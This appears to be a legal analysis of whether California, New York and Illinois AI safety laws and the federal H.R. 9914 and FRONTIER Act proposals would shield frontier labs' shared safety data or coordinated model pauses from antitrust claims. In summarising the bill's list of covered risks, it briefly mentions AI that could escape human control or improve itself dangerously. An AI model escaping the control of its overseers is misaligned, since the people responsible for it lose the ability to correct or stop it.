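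SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply, and how they review those safeguards before releasing the model.

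Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties.

SB 53 does not mention antitrust or authorise developers to agree with one another. The labs' best argument for clear articulation would probably be that a developer's framework must describe how it approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices", and competitors have to reach a consensus somehow. But the duty is only to describe an approach, and labs can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on when to sell it. An agreement to stop selling is not the ordinary result of that duty, so the argument would fail for the same reason as the Georgia hospital authority's.

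Other parts of the statute suggest that it was not meant to displace competition. The legislature found that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". It also provided that the statute does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. That clause does not name antitrust law, but it makes it harder to argue that California implicitly set antitrust duties aside.

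SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send, but this review comes only after an incident. The statute does not direct the office to approve a framework before a lab uses it, or to decide whether a lab was right to release a model. The attorney general can sue a lab that ignores its own framework, but the statute sets no minimum level of safety for the framework. A lax framework may therefore comply if it covers the required subjects and the lab follows it.

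The statute does not protect the data pool from antitrust law either. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, and it must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027. But the statute has no procedure for giving one lab's reports to another. If A, B and C exchange copies of the reports they send to the state, they do so on their own initiative. That exchange is probably lawful anyway, provided they share only technical information.

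### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, according to a law-firm note cited by AI Law Wiki. Public.Law's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* lists headings for definitions, transparency about training and using frontier models, violations, duties, scope and severability. None of them concerns antitrust or agreements between developers, though a lab relying on the Act should check the amended text.

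The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she announced that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and report each year. This could give New York more expertise than most states have. But assessing a developer does not amount to approving its agreement with a rival, and the office could not supervise that agreement without the power to refuse its terms.

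### Illinois and its annual audits

Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026. Most of the Act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins considers the audit the Act's most significant departure from the California and New York laws.

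The auditor must have no financial interest in the lab, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It reports whether the lab has substantially complied with its framework and disclosure duties, describes any material deviation, and assesses the lab's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

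A court would be unlikely to accept this as active supervision. The auditor is a private company that mainly checks whether the lab followed the statute and the lab's own framework. The state receives the audit report after the lab has made that year's decisions. Officials must also review safety incident reports, which labs have to send within 72 hours, but the Act provides no procedure for approving an agreement to withhold a model.

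One Illinois provision looks more like licensing. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its main owners. The official who accepts it does not decide whether the company's models are safe or whether the company may agree with a competitor to delay them.

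The Act's definition of a "person", which determines who has to obey the Act, includes a "group of persons acting in concert". A legislature can regulate such groups without permitting them to act in concert, although a creative lawyer might cite the definition as recognition that labs can act together. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Act from its definitions to its severability clause and mentions no antitrust provision.

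The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act and that it creates no "private right of action". That phrase could mislead a lab, because it means only that a customer cannot sue the lab for breaking the Illinois Act. The customer can still sue under federal antitrust law.

The other phrase is "safe harbor", which the law firm Wilson Sonsini uses for provisions that let labs meet state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, these provisions cover only incident reports, while Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and audits. Each safe harbor applies only to the state's own safety law, so it doesn't protect labs from antitrust claims.

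### SB 813: private bodies with state recognition

California's SB 813 comes closest to the pattern in the immunity cases, where a government-recognised private body makes decisions for an industry. It creates a category of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, a broader law on AI auditors, on 9 September 2026.

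The first AI version of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill was much more ambitious. It would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These bodies would have set safety standards, certified models that met them and withdrawn certification from models that did not. The standards would have been voluntary, according to McNerney's office, but developers who met them would have received legal protection. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* describes industry consortia as one type of organisation that could have qualified.

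The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill's proposed protection as civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. If someone used a certified model to commit fraud, for example, the victim might have been unable to recover damages from the developer. This is different from antitrust immunity, which would protect labs against a customer's claim that they had conspired to delay their models.

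Lawmakers gradually removed most of this. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) first reduced the protection to a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Later drafts dropped certification by private regulators and had a new state commission designate IVOs. In one, the commission would also have developed standards for assessing models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version in which auditors could have assessed a model against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has no commission and no presumption of reasonable care.

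Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. Applicants must submit the tests, measurements and methods they propose to use. Once designated, an IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising its standards and disclosing changes in its governance or funding. If someone sues a developer for harm, a court may consider an audit that followed the standards, but the audit does not decide the case.

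No developer has to use an IVO. Under *Southern Motor Carriers*, that alone would not defeat clear articulation. The larger problem is that SB 813 does not permit the relevant restraint, an agreement among developers about when to release models. It allows the state to recognise expert auditors, who can do their work without such an agreement. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria do not amount to state endorsement of any AI system.

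### Who sits on an IVO, and who can overrule it

Under SB 813, the agency has to consider whether an IVO is independent of the company it assesses, free from that company's control and able to manage conflicts of interest. The bill does not specify who must sit on the IVO's board. An IVO can charge the company the market rate but cannot agree to a fee that depends on the result.

A body controlled by A, B and C would have trouble meeting these criteria. Each lab might argue that it holds only a few seats and cannot control the body alone. But if the IVO assessed A's model while A's employees helped run the IVO, the agency would have good reason to refuse or withdraw designation. Still, the agency only has to "consider" independence, and the statute sets no limit on how many seats the labs may hold together.

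If such a body did obtain designation, it would need active supervision, as the North Carolina dental board did, but SB 813 does not provide it. The agency can suspend or end an IVO's designation for reasons such as dishonesty, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity, but SB 813 gives it no power to change a particular rule or reverse a particular test result.

An official who can only end a designation may have to choose between accepting a bad rule and losing a competent auditor. Suppose an IVO has excellent tests but requires labs to withhold failed models for far longer than is needed for safety. The agency has no express power to order a shorter period. The SEC had more control over the stock exchange's rules in *Silver*, and the exchange still had no immunity.

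The original bill would have involved the state more closely. The attorney general would have written minimum requirements for risk-reduction plans and examined each organisation's plan before designating the organisation. But approving a general plan every three years would not have shown that an official had reviewed each restraint the organisation later imposed. The sponsors would have had to require that review before labs could rely on the scheme for antitrust immunity.

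SB 813 does bring competitors together in one setting. The agency must convene working groups on its standards and criteria, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may advise the agency on what auditors should measure, but the agency decides. Antitrust law's protection for lobbying would usually cover their advice. If the same engineers agreed among themselves to delay their next models until the criteria were ready, neither that protection nor the state's invitation would cover the agreement.

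### AB 1405: a register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates the people who sell AI audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register by January 2029, and from then on auditors must register before offering audits of compliance with state AI law. An auditor cannot review its own work or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the same lab during the previous 12 months.

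The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the register and refer them to the attorney general. These powers apply to auditors, not to agreements among the labs that hire them. If AB 1405 limits competition at all, it limits who may sell audits. It does not permit three labs to limit competition in AI models.

The statute also directs the auditor to give its report to the lab, but does not require it to file each report with the agency. Officials may therefore never see the safety findings unless they investigate or another law requires disclosure. This is a sensible way to improve the quality of audits, but it does not make anyone in government responsible for reviewing what labs do after a model fails an audit.

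### The results for the five laws

All five laws fail both conditions for an agreement among labs to withhold models.

| Law | What it orders and who enforces it | Clear articulation of a policy to displace competition | Active supervision of the labs' agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and incident reports; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | No; it authorises no agreement between developers and does not mention antitrust | No; officials review incidents, but do not approve frameworks or release decisions |
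| California SB 813 | State designation of voluntary IVOs; the Government Operations Agency can suspend or end a designation | No; it recognises auditors without permitting a shared rule on releases, and does not mention antitrust | No; the agency can remove an IVO but has no power to change its rules |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and independence of AI auditors; the same agency can remove them or refer them to the attorney general | No; it regulates who may sell audits and does not mention antitrust | No; it does not require officials to review audit findings or agreements between labs |
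| New York RAISE Act | Transparency and incident reports; the attorney general can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation | No; its headings concern individual developers' duties, not agreements or antitrust | No known power to approve or change an agreement between labs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frameworks, incident reports and annual audits; the attorney general can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation | No; it regulates each developer, and LegiScan's summary mentions no antitrust clause | No; private auditors check compliance, and officials receive their reports afterwards |

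Even on a more generous reading of the statutes, timing would be a problem. At the start of December 2026, only SB 53 imposes duties that labs already have to meet. California has until 2028 to write its procedures for IVOs and until 2029 to open the register. Officials cannot have supervised an agreement under this system because they have not yet built it.

### A shared 90-day rule

Suppose it is 2029, and California has designated an IVO that is independent of the labs. The IVO requires any model that fails its biological-weapons test to stay off the market for 90 days. Labs A, B and C agree with one another to follow this requirement. A's new model fails on 1 March, so A withholds it until 30 May. A business customer sues all three labs, claiming that the agreement forced it to keep paying for an inferior model.

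The rule is milder than the pause agreement because B and C can still sell models that pass. But the labs have still promised their competitors to withhold products under certain conditions. Under the laws as enacted, state-action immunity does not apply. SB 813 does not articulate a policy of letting rivals adopt a common withholding rule, and the agency has no power to review the 90 days.

**The state approves the rule.** Suppose the Government Operations Agency writes to the IVO before March that it has studied the test and approves the rule. This improves the record, but neither condition is met. The agency cannot supply clear articulation, because the legislature must choose to displace competition. The letter is weak evidence of supervision, because SB 813 gave the agency no power to refuse or change the rule. If the legislature had given it that power and the agency had examined the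 rule's substance, the supervision condition would be met. The labs would then need only a clear state policy covering agreements to withhold models.

**The state can veto the rule.** Suppose the legislature amends SB 813 so that every IVO must file its rules, and the agency may veto any of them within 60 days. The agency receives the 90-day rule and does nothing. The rule probably still fails the clear articulation condition, because most auditing rules concern tests and records, and a general power to veto them does not show that the legislature expected labs to withhold products together. The rule also fails the active supervision condition, because under *Ticor* the power to object does not establish that an official reviewed the rule.

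**The labs hold a majority of the seats.** If the original law applied but employees of A, B and C held five of the IVO's nine seats, clear articulation would fail as before. Active supervision would also fail, and the labs would find it harder to present the rule as somebody else's judgement. The agency might end the designation because the IVO was no longer independent.

An IVO, unlike a state board, needs active supervision whoever controls it, so whether the labs hold a majority on its board matters less for immunity than for the underlying antitrust case. If the IVO is independent, the customer must prove that the labs agreed to follow its rule, but if the labs dominate the board, its minutes might show that they voted for the rule.

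The labs would have a good claim to immunity if the legislature authorised competing developers to adopt common rules for withholding dangerous models, and if an independent official examined this test and the 90-day period, considered the effect on customers, and approved the rule before A's model failed. The labs might then keep their majority on the IVO, much as California's raisin growers could propose and vote on a programme that a state commission had to approve.

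### A California rule and a national pause

Even if California passed a law that met both conditions, it might not protect a nationwide pause. The raisin case somewhat helps the labs, because most of the people who paid higher prices lived outside California. But the growers produced and packed their raisins in California. When Chief Justice Stone considered whether the programme interfered with interstate commerce, he relied partly on the fact that California regulated the raisins before they left for other states.

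A lab based in San Francisco may train a model at a data centre in Texas and sell access to a customer in Ohio. If California's officials have no authority over that training or sale, a decision to stop either one is hard to describe as California's own. The industry group BSA noted in its comments on SB 813 that companies develop and deploy AI across state and national borders. BSA was worried about conflicting technical standards, but conflicting competition policies could cause just as much trouble.

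The Constitution also limits a state's power over business elsewhere, though the limits are not very clear. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that tied the state's beer prices to those in neighbouring states. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of those pigs lived in other states. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if it has effects outside the state.

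By analogy, California could probably defend a ban on selling failed models to Californians more easily than a programme under which labs withheld them from Ohioans. Neither case concerned antitrust immunity, so a judge could distinguish both. But a lab's lawyer could not confidently advise that California's approval would defeat a federal antitrust claim over sales in Ohio.

The labs could limit their agreement to California customers, but this would make it much less useful. Someone in Nevada could still use a model to build a biological weapon that harms people in California. The labs could not limit a halt in training to one state's customers, because they train one model and sell it everywhere.

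The labs could instead seek approval from many states. Each state would need its own clear policy and official review, and different states might approve different terms. A state that refused could try to enforce its own antitrust law against the agreement. A federal statute overriding state AI laws might also remove the policies the labs' immunity depended on.

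## What a law would have to contain to create immunity, and whether to pass one

Congress could protect the pause agreement by passing an exemption or by creating a regulator with enough control over such agreements that courts would infer immunity. Creating a regulator might not be enough, because an agency can have every power it needs to keep AI models safe and still have no authority over agreements between rival labs.

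### A drafting specification

Judges use the Supreme Court's four factors to interpret existing statutes, but a drafter can also use them as a list of what to include in a new one. The table gives invented wording for a law meant to immunise an approved pause, beside wording that would probably fail to do so.

| What the law needs | Wording that should work | Wording that falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
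| Power over the specific cooperation | Developers may agree to withhold models only on terms the agency has approved, and the agency may change those terms | The agency shall promote the safe development of frontier models |
| A duty to review it | The agency shall examine the effects on safety and competition and give a written decision within 30 days | Developers shall notify the agency of any agreement |
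| Continuing use of that duty | Approval ends after 90 days unless the agency reviews the agreement again | Approval lasts until the agency withdraws it |
| Room for immunity | No savings clause or, better, a statement that an approved agreement does not violate the antitrust laws | Nothing in this Act changes the operation of the antitrust laws |

The first row matters most because the defendants in *Silver* and *Otter Tail* lost where the agency's power did not extend to the decision in dispute. The table includes the duty to consider competition because, in *Credit Suisse*, Justice Breyer gave weight to the SEC's similar duty.

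Congress can order an agency to review agreements, but it cannot give the agency a record of doing so. The brokers in *Gordon* could point to years of rate reviews, and the funds in *NASD* to decades of acceptance. A new AI agency would have no such record when it reviewed the first agreement to pause, which may be when the labs most need protection. If the law did not mention antitrust, the labs would have to hope that a court would find immunity despite the missing record.

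An express grant of immunity is therefore safer than leaving courts to infer it. If Congress lets an agency approve a pause, it can add a sentence immunizing the approved pause from antitrust law, as it did for international airline agreements. The same sentence should cover state antitrust law, because immunity that a court infers from a conflict between two federal statutes does not necessarily bar a claim under state law.

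### Three ways to write the law

**A binding duty to stop.** Congress could require every developer whose model fails a specified test to stop training and releasing it until an agency clears it. Labs A, B and C would then not need a pause agreement, and the duty would also bind lab D, which might never have signed one. The test would be hard to choose because models change quickly, and a threshold set in a statute may soon be too strict or too lax. If A, B and C thought the legal threshold too lax and agreed on a stricter one, they would need immunity again. The duty would also not protect the data pool unless Congress separately required or permitted the labs to share their results.

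The labs could write safety rules through a self-regulatory organisation, a private body whose rules a federal agency could approve, change or reject. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from that month that the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA, which oversees American brokers, is the successor to the dealers' association that won antitrust immunity in *NASD*.

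The securities model would suit both sample agreements if Congress copied all of it. The SEC generally has to approve a FINRA rule before it takes effect, and it can review FINRA's decisions about individual firms. In 1963 the SEC had no power to review such decisions by the New York Stock Exchange, and the Exchange lost *Silver*. An AI agency with both powers could approve one rule on sharing incident reports and another on withholding models that fail a test. The labs would then have a strong claim to implied immunity for following those rules, but not for privately agreeing to go further. A president could encourage the labs to form such a body, but only Congress could give an agency the power to approve its rules.

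The risk is that the largest labs would write rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. North Carolina's dentists and the makers of steel conduit kept competitors out through bodies meant to protect the public. Congress could reduce this risk by giving most board seats to people outside the industry and by making the agency consider how each rule affects small developers.

Congress could pass a **narrow express exemption** declaring that certain safety agreements do not violate antitrust law. This would need no new agency, so it could take effect almost immediately. But the labs would decide what safety requires, subject to any conditions in the statute. Most of the 2026 debate about a waiver concerns this design.

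### The exemption before Congress

The main proposal for an exemption is H.R. 9914, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with eight cosponsors from both parties, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, lead the effort in the Senate.

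Banks's office presented the bill as a defence against Chinese spying and "distillation", in which a competitor copies an advanced model cheaply by training on its answers. The headline of Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) mentions only espionage. But the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes much further, with one exemption for sharing information and another for agreeing to slow down.

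Both exemptions depend on a list of "covered" security risks. The list includes AI that could substantially help someone build a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, disrupt critical infrastructure, or escape the control of the people responsible for it. It also includes AI that could improve itself in a way that creates such dangers, and the theft or threatening use of AI by certain foreign countries, including China.

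**The data pool** fits the first exemption well. The exemption lets labs exchange information about a covered risk in good faith without notifying anyone. It would apply to results that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not cover or may not cover, such as biological-weapons tests and overall scores on hacking tests. It does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

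A lab that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If B's test results reached A's sales team, and A used them to decide when to launch a competing product, A would lose its exemption. B might keep its exemption, because this condition applies to the company that receives the information.

The pause agreement could fit the second exemption, which allows labs to agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI if their only purpose is to reduce covered risks. Before they start, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

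The labs could stop work the same day they sent the notice, without waiting for an answer, and the exemption would apply even if no one at the department had read it. The title insurers in *Ticor* lost their immunity because of official silence, but silence would not matter here because Congress itself would have exempted the agreement.

### What the labs would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the labs must prove it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing covered risks. Under the bill's definition of "exclusive", at most an insubstantial part of the action may serve other purposes.

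Suppose the three labs notify the department on 1 March that they will withhold for 90 days any model that fails a biological-weapons test. A customer sues and obtains an email in which an executive at Lab A welcomes the chance to catch up with Lab B. Lab A can reply that the agreement's purpose is the same even if one executive welcomed a side effect. A jury might agree, but probably only after years of litigation, and the labs could owe triple damages if they lost.

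The pause agreement's rule that no lab may resume until all have clearance would be especially hard to defend. If A repairs its model and passes the test in April, withholding that model until B and C also pass does little to protect anyone from it. The customer would argue that the labs included the rule so that none of them could gain an advantage. The labs could fix this by letting each one resume as soon as its own model passes, but they might then be less willing to sign.

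The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent this if the labs failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. An administration that opposed a pause might argue on the second ground that the pause would let Chinese developers take the lead with dangerous systems. The labs would then have to defend in court their view of an international race as well as their view of their own models.

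The notices would be confidential and exempt from public-records requests. This would protect details about dangerous models, but customers and smaller developers might learn of a pause only when the labs announced it or a product failed to appear. Those harmed by the delay might therefore lack the information needed to challenge the agreement, though the department would receive it.

The bill would not help the companies that California subscribers sued in September over an alleged agreement to slow down. It requires labs to give notice before they begin a pause, and it does not excuse earlier pauses.

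### What changed between June and July

Latta had offered an earlier version in June, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Small differences in wording between the two versions can matter a lot.

| | Latta's June amendment | The Senate bill in July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What labs may do about a pause | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay | Coordinate or enter into agreements to delay or limit AI |
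| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| When the government can defeat the exemption | When either agency determines that the labs are acting in bad faith or unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts | When the labs fail to prove their purpose, or the Attorney General shows that covered risks are likely to rise overall |

The June wording clearly protected talks about a pause, but a customer could have argued that it did not protect the resulting promise. The July wording removes most of that doubt. It also makes the exemption more dependable. Under the June version, an official could withdraw the exemption by deciding that the labs were being unreasonable, so labs that had obeyed an agreement for months might have lost their protection after a change of leadership at the FTC.

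The July bill has a gap that Congress should close. Its rule against boycotts, price-fixing and market allocation applies only to the exemption for sharing information. Suppose developers A, B and C agree to pause and to cut off D, a smaller developer that refuses to join, from tools it needs to train its models. A, B and C would still have to prove that safety was their only purpose, and they might well fail. But Congress could spare D a lawsuit by excluding such boycotts from both exemptions.

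### The defence bill and the calendar

The exemption's quickest route into law was the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in that legislation earlier in the year. The final bill has to reconcile the House and Senate versions, so an exemption included in one of them could still be dropped.

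In early December, the negotiators had agreed to include three measures on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They had not yet released the final package. Until they do, the labs cannot be sure it contains the exemption, which would not protect them until the bill became law.

If the defence bill leaves the exemption out, H.R. 9914 will lapse with the present Congress in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their prospects may be reasonable, since Democrats won both chambers in November and the bill has supporters in both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the bill's House backers, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, also lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Don Beyer.

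### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for a federal regulator is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the July version. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for labs' safety plans, receive their incident reports and license IVOs.

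The bill would place its heaviest duties on developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether it controls catastrophic risks well enough that its models' expected benefits outweigh them. The IVO would report at least every six months. California's SB 813, by contrast, leaves the use of an IVO voluntary.

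If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could order the lab to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. A lab that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

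This would be real authority over frontier models, which no federal body now has by statute. But the July text contains neither an antitrust exemption nor a savings clause, so a lab seeking immunity for the pause agreement would have to rely on the four factors.

The lab would have its best case on the last factor, because dangerous training and releases are central to what the bill regulates, but it would struggle on the others. The Under Secretary would review each lab's safety plan, and the Secretary would issue orders to particular developers, but neither would have the power to approve an agreement between developers. There would be no enforcement record at first. Antitrust law also would not conflict with an order to stop, because each lab could obey its own order without promising anything to a rival.

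The FRONTIER Act could still make the pause agreement less necessary. If the Secretary found that models from A, B and C each presented an imminent catastrophic risk, orders to all three would achieve most of what the labs wanted from one another. But the labs might want to pause earlier, when a test first shows a worrying ability, while the Secretary must wait until the risk is imminent and must lift the order once the risk has passed.

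As with the export directive against Anthropic, an order to A would not protect any agreement that went beyond it. The order would not protect B and C if they promised A that they would stop too, or any of the three if they agreed not to resume after it lapsed.

The bill would also weaken any claim that officials had informally approved a pause. It would make emergency orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab would struggle to argue in court that a phone call from the White House amounted to regulation, because Congress would have made such restrictions unenforceable without a formal order.

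The bill would not directly help the data pool. Labs would send incident reports to the Under Secretary, who would have to restrict access to officials with a specific need to know. The bill has no procedure for passing A's report to B and C. The labs could still exchange copies themselves, but ordinary antitrust law would apply, as it does now.

### Pre-emption and the state route

The FRONTIER Act would override, or pre-empt, state laws that impose new duties on AI developers about safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the provision targets closely related state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

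None of those laws gives labs state-action immunity today, so pre-empting them would not remove any protection, but it would make it harder for a state to create that immunity later. A state legislature could argue that a new law allowing labs to pause together is not pre-empted because it imposes no duty on them. Even if a court agreed, state officials would have lost the power to demand the audits and incident reports they would use to supervise the pause.

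The labs would still be subject to state antitrust law, because the bill lets states enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, such as laws against conspiracies to restrict output. The bill could therefore remove state rules that might one day have supported immunity, while still letting customers sue the labs under state law.

The pre-emption clause may change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet accepted the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when labs use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Those changes would strengthen the regulator but would not give it power over agreements between labs or exempt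 those agreements from antitrust law.

The FRONTIER Act and the antitrust exemption, H.R. 9914, are also moving separately. The first is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the second went to Judiciary (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress could pass either one alone. If it passed both, courts would have even less reason to infer immunity from the FRONTIER Act, because Congress would have shown that it knew how to exempt an AI safety agreement and had attached conditions to the exemption.

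### How the proposals compare

In November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another AI bill in the House. An outline contains no legal text, so a court could not apply it to either agreement. When a bill follows, the labs should check it for an antitrust exemption, a savings clause, and any power to approve agreements between developers.

| Proposal | Data pool | Pause agreement |
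| --- | --- | --- |
| Schiff-Banks bill and H.R. 9914, on the Senate text | Covered | Covered, if the labs give notice and prove their purpose |
| Latta's June amendment | Covered | It covers talks about a pause; the promise itself is less certain |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not covered | Not covered, though an emergency order could replace it for a time |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan was reportedly rewriting it | Not covered | Not covered |
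| Jacobs-Maloy-Beyer outline | Not covered | Not covered |
| A body modelled on FINRA | Covered, if Congress lets an agency approve its sharing rules | Covered, if Congress lets an agency approve its rules on withholding models |

As written, only the first two proposals in the table would protect a safety agreement, and neither was law at the start of December 2026.

### What the Justice Department can do without Congress

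The Justice Department's business review procedure suits the data pool. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it had no present intention to challenge a programme for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. In a similar letter, the department could tell labs which test results they may share and how to keep commercial plans out of the exchange.

A favourable letter for the pause agreement would give the labs less protection than immunity. It might make a criminal prosecution very unlikely if the labs had described the plan honestly. But the department could later change its mind and bring a civil case, and everyone else could still sue. The letter would also cover only the plan the labs had described, so they would have to ask again if they added a restriction.

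General guidance has the same limits but helps more companies. The department and the FTC could explain how they view joint safety tests, common standards and shared information about dangerous capabilities. As of July 2026, they had not replaced their withdrawn collaboration guidelines. New guidelines could not make an unlawful pause lawful, but they could show small labs, which cannot afford extensive legal advice on every project, that ordinary safety cooperation is usually lawful.

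### Whether Congress should pass an exemption

The main argument for immunity is that uncertainty stops useful cooperation before anyone can test whether it is legal. Nicholas Felstead makes this argument, which reflects how companies behave. A lab's lawyer who sees even a small chance of triple damages may tell the safety team not to join a project that would probably have survived in court, and the project then never happens, without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

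The law journal Just Security adds that competition leaves each lab less time to build safeguards, because a careful lab may lose ground to a faster one. It also argues that labs need to act jointly against distillation, which otherwise spreads advanced abilities to hostile states. It supports the Schiff-Banks bill as a remedy for both problems. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters, along with the advocacy group Encode AI and several trade associations. Google would benefit from the exemption, so its support is weaker evidence of public need than a customer's would be.

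The waiver Dario Amodei requested in September was narrower than the bill. It would have covered only conversations, not an agreement to stop, so people arguing about "the waiver" sometimes mean different things.

Jonathan Kanter, the former antitrust chief, objects that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. OpenAI has similarly said that its current talks with other labs need no waiver. Good evidence supports them on information sharing, since the labs' sharing agreement and cross-testing in 2025 needed no new law. Felstead can answer that nobody can count the projects that lawyers stopped. For the data pool, though, clear guidance and a permanent renewal of the 2015 Act might solve most of the problem while weakening antitrust law less than an exemption would.

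That evidence does not settle whether the labs need an exemption for the pause agreement. The law could allow them to share test results but not to promise one another that they will act on them. Kanter's argument would cover a pause only if a court accepted the pause as legitimate collaboration, which the engineers' case makes doubtful. That case also gives the labs a respectable reason to ask for a law, because the Supreme Court told industries that consider competition dangerous to make that argument to Congress.

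Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, suspects that established labs want regulation and an exemption to keep competitors out. His predecessor Lina Khan and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, also object to a waiver. Exclusion is a serious worry, especially if the leading labs control a self-regulatory organisation whose rules everyone would have to follow. A voluntary pause raises less concern because it could give a lab that did not sign a chance to catch up.

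The voluntary pause has the opposite problem. A, B and C may be unwilling to stop while D continues, so they will be tempted to pressure D. If they cannot pressure D, they may not pause at all. A binding legal duty avoids both difficulties because it applies to everyone, and that is a good reason to prefer it if Congress can agree on a test.

The Schiff-Banks bill lets the labs decide whether a pause does more good than harm, and requires them to justify the decision if someone sues. This is quick, which could matter a great deal if a test revealed an immediate danger. But it lets competitors judge whether the public would benefit from their selling less, which antitrust law usually doesn't allow.

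Congress could keep the speed and remove much of the risk by treating emergency halts differently from longer pauses. It could exempt a halt of perhaps two weeks as soon as the labs gave notice, and require an independent agency to approve anything longer. The agency would hear from customers and developers that had not joined the pause, and would publish its reasons with dangerous details removed. It would need expertise that the Antitrust Division lacks, so this system would take longer to set up than the exemption now before Congress.
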